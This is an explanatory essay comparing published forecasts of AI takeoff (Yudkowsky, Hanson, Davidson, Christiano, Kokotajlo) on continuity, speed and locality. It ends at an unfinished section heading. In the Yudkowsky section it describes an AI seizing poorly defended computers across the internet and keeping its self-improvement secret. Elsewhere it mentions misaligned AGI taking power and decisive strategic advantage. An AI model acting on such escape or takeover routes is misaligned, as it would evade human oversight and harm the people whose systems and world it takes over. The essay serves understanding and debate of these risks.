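# How published views of AI takeoff differ on continuity, speed and locality

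## What continuity, speed and locality measure

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or from a first large effect on the world, to far beyond it. Takeoff is distinct from "timelines", which concern how long it will take to build advanced AI. In a textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, timelines run until advanced AI arrives, and takeoff follows. The idea that dramatic change might follow its arrival goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage that the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The process behind it is now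 called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

The course of a takeoff matters because it determines how much time people have to respond. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes three effects of a faster takeoff. Less time passes between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Safety researchers have less time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still harmless. AI progress also has less time to spread around the world, which makes it more likely that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

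Most of the argument has used the words "fast" and "slow", which have caused a good deal of confusion. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, recalls long assuming that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano popularized a different usage, in which a slow takeoff is a smooth one. A smooth takeoff may well finish sooner because, as Raemon points out, AI helps to build better AI throughout it, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI isn't seriously used for AI development until near the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same point by overlaying the two curves, with the "slow" one higher at every point.

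The term "rapid takeoff" can refer to where progress happens as much as to how long it takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a forecast survey for the research organisation RAND, lists under "rapid takeoff" a scenario in which one project outpaces the rest of the world.

The terms "fast" and "slow" cover three separate properties. Continuity is how closely progress follows its earlier trend, without a large sudden step. Speed is the calendar time between two stated milestones, or the rate of growth at a stated point. Locality is how much the gains stay inside one project instead of spreading across many firms and countries. Placing a forecast on any of these scales requires some choices, and different choices can move the same forecast from one end of the scale to the other.

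### Continuity

A usable measure of continuity comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by a research group that wanted to know whether AI is likely to progress in jumps. It expresses a jump in years of progress at the previous rate:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ previous progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose the last reading, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that actually passed gives a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything bigger large. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once does not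 count as having jumped, as AI Impacts (2019) explains in a note on its methods.

Whether progress looks continuous depends heavily on the quantity measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though on weak evidence. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. For AI, the candidates include a benchmark score, the share of human tasks that AI could do, and world output (the total value of goods and services produced in a year), and a jump in one would not necessarily appear in the others.

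Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps of ten years or more if one expects linear or exponential growth. AI Impacts also found a hyperbolic curve, one whose doubling time keeps shrinking, on which the same ships show no such jumps. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, progress in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but no point comes even ten years early against a single straight line through all the records. Four points do if the records are split into several straight lines. The researchers chose the trend by judgement and reconsidered it with each new data point, so the measure is less mechanical than the formula makes it look. This choice still causes confusion about AI. Two people can draw the same explosive curve for world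 output, and the one who thinks output has always grown hyperbolically will call it continuous while the one who extrapolates a constant percentage growth rate will call it a jump.

AI Impacts found at least one jump worth ten years of progress or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. Ten events produced a clear jump worth over a century. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are roughly an upper limit on how common jumps are. The two AI trends in the collection show no jump above ten years. One tracks the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other tracks error rates in image recognition around AlexNet, the program that won the field's main contest in 2012. The AlexNet comparison is weak evidence because it rests on only two years of earlier results.

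A jump is different from a lot of growth, as two invented examples show. Suppose one quantity has long doubled every month. In a year it grows 2^12 = 4,096-fold, but there is no jump because every reading falls on the earlier trend. Suppose a second quantity used to double every five years, then grows eightfold in a single month and stalls. Eightfold is three doublings, or fifteen years of growth at the old rate, so it counts as a moderate jump. Over the year, though, the second quantity still grows only eightfold, and the first grows 512 times as much.

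An acceleration is harder to classify because the size of the jump depends on how often progress is measured. Suppose a quantity that used to double every year starts doubling every month. Someone who takes monthly readings, and extends the old trend from each one, finds the next point about eleven months early, which is far below the threshold. Someone who takes yearly readings finds twelve doublings where the old trend predicted one, a jump of eleven years. People outside an AI company may see only its occasional releases, so their position is closer to that of the yearly reader.

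### Speed

A smooth takeoff can be arbitrarily fast. Ord starts from a standard equation for the feedback from AI to AI research, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of AI capability and k and r are constants. Capability grows without jumps in both of the cases he considers, exponentially when r equals 1 and hyperbolically when r is above 1. Hyperbolic growth approaches infinity at a finite date, although Ord expects something outside the model to stop the real process before then.

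Measuring takeoff speed requires choosing a start and an end point. Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), while Christiano looks at how long successive doublings of world output take. Davidson's main measure starts when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily take over all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. These tasks include the thinking part of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong and deciding what to do from second to second. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks in this broad sense.

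Davidson's estimates depend heavily on the choice of milestones. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he gives about even odds that the economy-wide interval from 20% to 100% lasts under three years, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. The chance drops to about 30% for the interval between AI that could automate 20% of AI research and AI that could automate all of it. He expects AI to become able to do AI research before it can do the rest of the economy's work, so when the economy-wide interval starts, AI can already automate more than 20% of AI research and progress is faster. His best guess is that getting from AGI to superintelligence takes less than a year, unless humanity chooses to go slower.

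All three figures are one person's answers to the question "how long is takeoff?" Figures from different authors are even harder to compare. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median of about one year, with wide error margins, for the time from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. Readers can learn very little about whether Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Davidson by comparing their one year with his three.

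The other choice is which change to time. Davidson separates capability takeoff, the rise in what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, the rise in AI's effect on the economy, technology or military power. His 20%-to-100% measure is of capability takeoff because it concerns what AI *could* readily automate, while actual automation is a matter of impact. By "readily" he means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year if it made this a priority.

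Either capability or impact can take off faster than the other. Capability takeoff could be fast and impact takeoff slow if regulation, safety worries and other obstacles kept advanced AI out of the economy and gave way only over several decades. Impact could rise more steeply than capability if organisations adopted more advanced AI with less delay than its predecessors, because effects that had lagged behind would then catch up. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI's economic effect close to zero until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human ones, suddenly takes power by force. For aligned AI, he guesses with low confidence that going from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% would take about three years for capability and about ten for actual deployment.

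Neither capability nor impact is plainly the better thing to time. Davidson thinks impact probably matters more but trusts his capability forecasts further, since a forecast of impact needs all the same assumptions plus several more about factories, laws and the tedious work of integration. Output can also diverge from capability. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold while physical capital and technology stay fixed. But capability is hard to measure. Nobody can straightforwardly observe "the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate", and Davidson concedes that such measures risk resting on made-up concepts that come out of a growth model. Sarma and colleagues add the case that worries many people most, in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anything reaches the market. Someone watching the economy would then see no takeoff,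 even though people inside the laboratory were seeing a fast one.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are too vague to serve as milestones and that progress in physical technology is a more illuminating measure. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. By this measure, even a "slow" takeoff may offer little comfort. The one she sketches on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, still leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years.

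*Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) goes further and proposes replacing calendar time with the amount of useful safety work that humanity can do between the two milestones. If progress toward human-level AI also made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, a takeoff of a few days might leave room for plenty of work. So calendar speed alone cannot determine how dangerous a takeoff would be. But safety work is hard to use as a unit, whereas forecasts in calendar time can at least be proved wrong. The essay's examples, such as the number of safety papers published between the milestones, are admittedly anecdotal, and a reader replied that nobody knows how much work would be enough.

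### Locality

Measuring locality first requires choosing a unit, such as a company or a country. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) reports with some surprise that Christiano found a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) plausible for a major nation but implausible for anything as small as a corporation. The apparent dispute about concentration was therefore partly about the size of the actor. Some disagreement remained, because Kokotajlo added that small entities often gain control of large ones, such as a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, without a war between them. A RAND report uses larger units. It models two competing economies and tracks several gaps between the leader and the follower, including the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy it, and their hardware, so a country can be ahead on one measure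 and behind on another.

Then there is the lead itself, which one can count in months or as a ratio of capability. When capability grows exponentially, the two are tied together:

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead of its rival is 1.19 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 8 times as capable. A leader that stays 1.19 times as capable while the doubling time falls from a year to a month has its lead cut from three months to about a week.

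| Doubling time of capability | Ratio from a three-month lead | Lead that gives a ratio of 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 3 months | 2 | about 3 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 | about 1 week |

Kokotajlo's review is a rare public admission of confusing a lead counted in ideas with a lead in clock time. In 2019 he had argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a technological lead of 30 years had probably been enough for one since the Industrial Revolution. With progress ten to a hundred times faster, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are reasonably common. He now compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate down the same ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, keeps growing, but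 the gap in time stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project keeps its discoveries to itself. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

Some claims that sound purely arithmetical depend on whether the leader's time lead stays fixed. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Cotra imagines a six-month lead in AI turning into a centuries-long lead in weapons technology. Both assume that the time lead stays fixed while the ratio grows, as in the middle column of the table. Kokotajlo's correction gives a reason to doubt that assumption, and its strength depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from ideas that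 its rivals can also use.

Ratios have a weakness too, because capability has no agreed unit. Ord notes that recent models often track the computational efficiency of AI, partly to avoid the difficulty of measuring intelligence. A ratio of 8 on that scale means that the same chips can run eight times as many AI workers. The system is not necessarily eight times as clever, and the ratio does not measure how much power over a rival it would bring.

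### Placing a view

To place a published view on these axes, a reader needs answers to six questions.

- Which quantity is the author describing: test results, the share of tasks AI could do, world output, military power?
- Which milestones start and stop the clock?
- Which baseline does the author expect progress to follow in the absence of a jump?
- Which unit holds the lead (firm, country or the world as a whole), and does the author count that lead in time or as a ratio?
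- When did the author say it?
- With what confidence?

Few authors answer all six, and silence on one of them is no evidence of a position.

The date has become more important lately. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects revised forecasts that followed a November report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One is from Christiano, who is associated with the smooth sense of "slow takeoff". He now thinks the world is on course for very rapid progress very soon, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. His 2018 definition and 2026 forecast are compatible, but a summary that describes his view only as "slow" is misleading.

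Two views can also turn out to be closer than they seem once people state their probabilities. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, expecting a debate. They differed mainly on how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and they agreed that this was not a huge gap.

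## Yudkowsky: a fast takeoff inside one project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known account of an abrupt takeoff. He set it out in late 2008 in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought AI was likely at some point to undergo "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". By "fast" he meant over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and by "local" he meant within one AI system rather than across the economy. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule.

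He also wrote that an AI's development would not be smooth, for two kinds of reasons. A sudden gain in hardware, or the addition of one missing component, would produce a jump. An AI learning to do AI research, or using its abilities to improve its own design, would only change the rate of growth.

### Feedback that dies out or runs away

Yudkowsky considered recursive self-improvement the sharpest break with the past. If an AI finds a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses, it can switch to the new one and become slightly better at finding the next improvement. People have never been able to do this. Writing and science changed what people know, but not the circuitry of their brains.

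He illustrated the effect with a bond. An investor who spends every interest payment has received $10 after one year and $20 after two, so the total follows y = mt, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. An investor who reinvests each payment in more bonds earns interest on everything accumulated so far. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, and its solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt).

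In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that weak feedback changes the rate of progress very little. His test is to suppose that the output improves and ask whether progress speeds up. If Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, chips might double in power every 17 months instead of every 18. If the engineers were software running on Intel's chips, hardware that had doubled in power six times would make them work 64 times as fast. A reader objected that nobody could design modern chips on old computers. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use clusters of the old machines at little extra cost, though he admitted he did not work there and was guessing.

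Yudkowsky reasoned that natural selection, a roughly constant force, had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that human brains, also roughly constant, had then produced knowledge at an exponential pace or faster. If a system improves itself, he argued, this already accelerating process should become much faster, unless each gain is too small to bring about the next. For example, an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code, gain perhaps 50% in speed and never improve again. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He thought a gradual rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a requirement he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

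The equations alone don't support such a stark choice. With a small m, dy/dt = my describes the growth of an ordinary savings account, and dy/dt = √y gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes. Yudkowsky himself doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these. He also judged that, of all the rates at which such a process might run, few would seem gradual to a human observer. That is a reasonable guess about probabilities, but it doesn't follow from the equations.

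In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson raised the problem of diminishing returns. He pointed out that growth loops are common, and that a real foom needs a loop much stronger than everything that works against it. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws. He argued that scientists spend so little of their effort on key insights, compared with red herrings and silly ideas, that correcting this alone might speed up the thinking part of research a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a good objection, because room for improvement is weak evidence of how hard the improvements are to find.

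Another objection is that history shows sharp changes in growth rates but not in levels. A critic raised it in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 mailing-list exchange, and Yudkowsky replied that he was reasoning from the behaviour of an abstract system, not from historical analogies. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, from the same year, he had argued that "even smooth functions turn sharp when positive feedback is added". Neither remark shows that there would be a jump rather than a steep curve. By 2008 he had a better answer, that feedback would also amplify any small unevenness along the way, such as a lucky insight or a temporary bottleneck.

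### Sudden gains in hardware

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a lot of computing power legally. Ten thousand times as much hardware might speed up its improvement only tenfold, but that would cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system and so have a greater effect. The extra hardware could therefore turn slow self-improvement into a runaway process.

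Yudkowsky pictured an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, which would be a true jump, at least in computing power. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. He also saw untapped potential in the speed of ordinary processors, which ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. In his view, once somebody worked out how to make computers think well, high-quality thought would suddenly run at computer speed.

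Yudkowsky granted that extra hardware helps little when an algorithm scales badly, and said he would not fear Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon. But he argued that human intelligence had not needed exponentially more hardware. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) nonetheless conceded that he had almost no quantitative grasp of how likely extra hardware was to start a takeoff. He had also said that it would not start one if the AI was already using much of the hardware available. Today's leading developers train their models on very large clusters, so this condition is closer to being met than it was in 2008.

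### A missing component

Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, but only humans have built a technological civilization. Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a mind becomes far more powerful once the last part is in place. If AI works the same way, a few final changes could turn a mediocre design into a spectacular one, and capability would jump even without self-improvement.

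He put little weight on the comparison, saying that it "lightly suggests" a threshold. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to accumulate, so the gap might have come from a long cascade of them. Evolution also could not have added one missing gear to a broken machine, since every ancestor had to work as an animal. Some of the difference might come from motivation, if early humans were more curious. In that case, AI developers should not expect a similar jump.

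The most serious objection is that much of the human advantage comes from culture. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and pass on what they learn through speech and writing. If the large gain came from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, it cannot happen again. Yudkowsky replied that humans may be only slightly past this threshold. AIs could copy themselves by the thousand and hand over complete skills, which people cannot do. The printing press also seems to have brought large returns long after speech and writing, which fits poorly with a single threshold. But he admitted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such hypotheses, which leaves the chimpanzee comparison as a single case with several possible causes.

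### AI that can do AI theory

Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. His test was whether it could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. Until then, programmers would supply most of the improvement, and the AI would change only part of its own design. Afterwards, it could improve the whole chain of ideas and tools that had produced it. He guessed this would happen at around the level of general human ability, though he called that intuition untrustworthy.

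Yudkowsky called the point at which an AI learns to do AI research a discontinuity, but reaching it mainly changes how fast the AI's abilities grow. Just after that point, the AI can do almost exactly what it could do the day before.

An obvious objection is that AI may take over research one task at a time. This is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models and works faster as a result, although no model yet designs its successor alone. Yudkowsky's 2008 account left little room for this phase, because he assumed that people would get no benefit from recursion while they were still pushing the AI along. He would presumably defend it as he did in 2013, when he allowed for minds that improve themselves slowly and steadily but thought that the range of such minds need not be wide and that any mind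 in it would be moving toward foom. That prediction was about a mind that improves without outside help, so a laboratory where people and AIs work together doesn't really test it.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recasts the dispute as a question of how much further improvement each gain produces when an AI reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction fades, and he called the AI equivalent an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up the whole economy at a pace that gives people some chance to react. If k is far above one and the AI can reinvest quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

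The time each round takes matters as much as the size of k. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without those neutrons, the reaction would have faded. If they had emerged immediately, with k unchanged, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would be like the slow reaction. Yudkowsky expected it to rewrite its software or rent existing computers instead, because short cycles bring such high returns. An investment that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour returns more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same year.

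His evidence that the returns are high comes mostly from human evolution. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, each step toward modern humans should have taken much longer than the last, but the fossil record shows no such slowdown. He also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, their brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, because less tissue could do the same thinking. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

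Natural selection and engineering face different problems, which weakens the argument. Yudkowsky agreed that their difficulty curves would not match, but he denied that this gave any reason to expect engineering to become abruptly harder just above the human level, where a takeoff would need to stall. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicts a sudden barrier there, but it is less effective against someone who expects improvement to get gradually harder at every level.

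Yudkowsky was also unsure how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. His median estimate lay somewhere between an improved optimizing compiler and many fast copies of an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave much less than even odds that the next AI to surpass all earlier combinations of intelligence and brute-force search would start an explosion. He thought it much more likely that some such AI would do so over the following decades.

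### Why the gains would stay in one project

Yudkowsky had separate reasons for expecting only one project to benefit. The first, in the 2008 posts, was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs saw the same apple and each built its own internal concept of it, whatever they later learned about apples would in effect be in two different languages, even if both ran the same code. The research projects of the time used very different designs, and nobody bought ready-made learned content to plug into a new system.

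Improvements to the code would be even harder to share, since a change that helps one design may be useless in another. AIs that understood AI theory could exchange general insights, but by his account an AI that good at AI theory would already be taking off. Yudkowsky compared humanity to a country in which no one can invest, because human brains can't accept upgrades. He thought people would be left out even if a whole community of AIs took off together.

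In 2013 Yudkowsky put more weight on the speed of the process. If a trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it. A rival only seven days behind could end up far behind in technology, but only if the lead stayed at seven days while progress sped up.

Hanson, who expected very fast growth across a whole economy, argued that successful methods would push out most competing designs and make sharing easy. Yudkowsky moved toward thinking a global takeoff "not completely unthinkable" because of this argument and because open-source chess programs had clearly sped up progress by sharing algorithms. He still leaned toward a local takeoff, mainly because he expected the returns to be very large.

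### How the view changed

Yudkowsky's view changed most on self-improvement. By late 2021 he had concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own 2008 position had been. He reasoned that systems that generalize had needed surprisingly little architectural complexity and that they improved quickly with more computing power. People might therefore scale an AI to somewhat above human level without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, summarizes his newer view as the possibility that ordinary improvement by humans will produce leaps large enough to pre-empt recursive self-improvement.

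Yudkowsky used Go as an example of a fast jump in capability. Within about two years, programs went from no match for professionals to far beyond them, because of better and simpler designs and without the programs improving themselves. Christiano, who debated him in 2021 and expected a smooth acceleration, thought jumps would be smaller in competitive industries than in Go, which had not been one.

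The revision strengthens the 2008 case for sudden leaps but complicates the claims about speed and locality. Sudden leaps no longer depend on a feedback loop that nobody has seen in full. But Yudkowsky also found it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began. If takeoff is measured from human-level AI, this pause would make it longer, however fast its last stage is. The revision also changes the case for locality, although Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion himself. Simple designs are easier to copy than the incompatible ones he described in 2008, while a reliance on computing power favours the projects that can buy the most of it.

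In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of its online supplement titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably". They accept that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been growing roughly exponentially, but deny that a smooth measure guarantees tame results. A nuclear pile can go smoothly from producing slightly less than one new neutron per neutron to slightly more, with completely different consequences. This claim about continuity is more modest than the 2008 one, because it allows the underlying measure to be smooth.

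Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer of the outcome than of how it will come about. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think the one easy prediction is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. According to Lawfare's review, the questions the book doesn't settle include what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

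### Where he stands on the three axes

On continuity, Yudkowsky expects abrupt change but has never required every stage to be abrupt. In 2008 he allowed that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him. He ruled out people smoothly improving an AI past the cleverest humans without setting off an explosion. In his 2021 remarks, he could now imagine people scaling a system beyond human level, but he has not accepted that the explosion might never come.

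Yudkowsky expected takeoff to take "weeks or hours", but his argument did not depend on that speed. Ten days after making the claim, he wrote in the debate with Hanson that a two-year foom would serve just as well. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, so human timescales all fall within a narrow range by a computer's standards. In 2013 he gave a range of seconds to years for the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. Critics often attack the shortest version. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, for example, takes foom to mean an explosion within days or hours, and refuting that would not refute the two-year version. But a slower foom relies more heavily on secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.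 Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Yudkowsky made his case for locality in 2008 and 2013, and he leaned strongly towards that view. He was most confident of it if the returns on self-improvement turned out to be very high. If they were more moderate, he thought policy might decide whether takeoff was local, because a project with enough money, hardware and talented researchers could pull ahead even if the gains would otherwise have spread.

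## Hanson: very fast growth across a whole economy

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, expects the world economy as a whole to grow far faster than it ever has. World output now doubles about every fifteen years, and Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time have ranged from days to four years. He rejects Yudkowsky's scenario of one project overtaking everybody else within weeks, and people often class his view as "slow takeoff" despite the fast growth he expects.

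### Growth modes

Hanson's forecast comes from economic history and doesn't depend on a theory of AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. Open Philanthropy credits him as the first to look at output rather than population over such a long period. He argued that history looks like a series of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a steady pace, separated by switches to a much faster pace. The table shows his preferred model from a May 2000 revision of the paper.

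| Mode | Start of dominance | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | not known |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 145-fold |
| Next mode (extrapolated) | uncertain | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | one of the three above |

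Brain size isn't a measure of output, and Hanson included it only as a reference. The industry row shows 6.3 years rather than the observed fifteen because the model treats the industrial transition as still under way. In the model, the economy is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the observed figure reflects a mix of old and new growth rates. For the last row, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by 145, for example, gives a little over two weeks.

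Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision depends on the choice of model. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, fits the data almost as well and gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. His published figures have varied accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message he wrote in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of his growth-modes paper, he gives a figure in days, though he writes that the data only "weakly" suggest this.

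Hanson trusted his dates less than his growth rates. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century instead of the actual 37-fold, because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. In 1998 he thought the next transition might come within about fifty years, but by 2023 he was saying "the next few centuries".

Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy didn't grow faster earlier is that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That is plausible, but it doesn't identify the threshold, and the historical pattern comes from three speed-ups, one of them in the size of brains. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the long-run data are so bad that elaborate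 statistics may add little to verbal argument. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether the trend can be extended at all, arguing by analogy that to predict whether a huge bomb would wipe out humanity, one should reason from how bombs work. Hanson does have an account of how the next mode could work, which can be judged separately from the historical pattern.

### Workers that an economy can manufacture

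In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson looked for an innovation that could speed up the whole economy. A great improvement in one sector would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the US economy. Labour is different because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages.

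Hanson's favourite candidate was the em, a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to record every neuron, model how each type of cell turns inputs into outputs, and run the result on a computer. The em could do whatever mental work the original person could. The first might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Employers would train a few ems intensively and copy the best, so education would cost no more than a software update. Many billions of ems, some with bodies a few millimetres tall, might work in a space the size of one skyscraper. He later wrote a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), about the society they would create.

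The growth itself doesn't depend on these details. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he first wrote in 1998, used a standard growth model and allowed machines to replace human workers. In slightly simplified notation, output grows each year by

g = (a + hn + mc) ÷ (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The letters h, m and k measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and other capital. Hanson set a at 1% and n at 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 34.7%.

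Before machines can replace people, h is 0.25, m is 0.02 and k is 0.5. The numerator of the fraction is 2.1% and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do all the work, labour's 0.25 moves from h to m. The numerator rises to 10.4% and the denominator falls to 0.23, so output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If output responds a fifth more strongly to each input, the doubling time drops below six months.

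The numerator grows fivefold because the cost of a worker now falls as fast as the price of computers. The denominator roughly halves because the economy can turn extra output into extra workers, who produce more output. Together, these changes make growth ten times as fast, even without Yudkowsky's feedback from AI to AI design. General technology still improves by only 1% a year, so the calculation doesn't depend on machines becoming cleverer or doing better research.

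Hanson called these estimates conservative, and in one respect they are, because growth can be much faster in another version of the model, where technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering h from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth is no longer steady but accelerates without end. This sensitivity to small changes in h is a reason to be wary of using that version as a forecast. The conservative model also has assumptions that favor fast growth, since it assumes that firms can produce new machines instantly and that the machines never wear out.

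### Why one project would not outgrow the world

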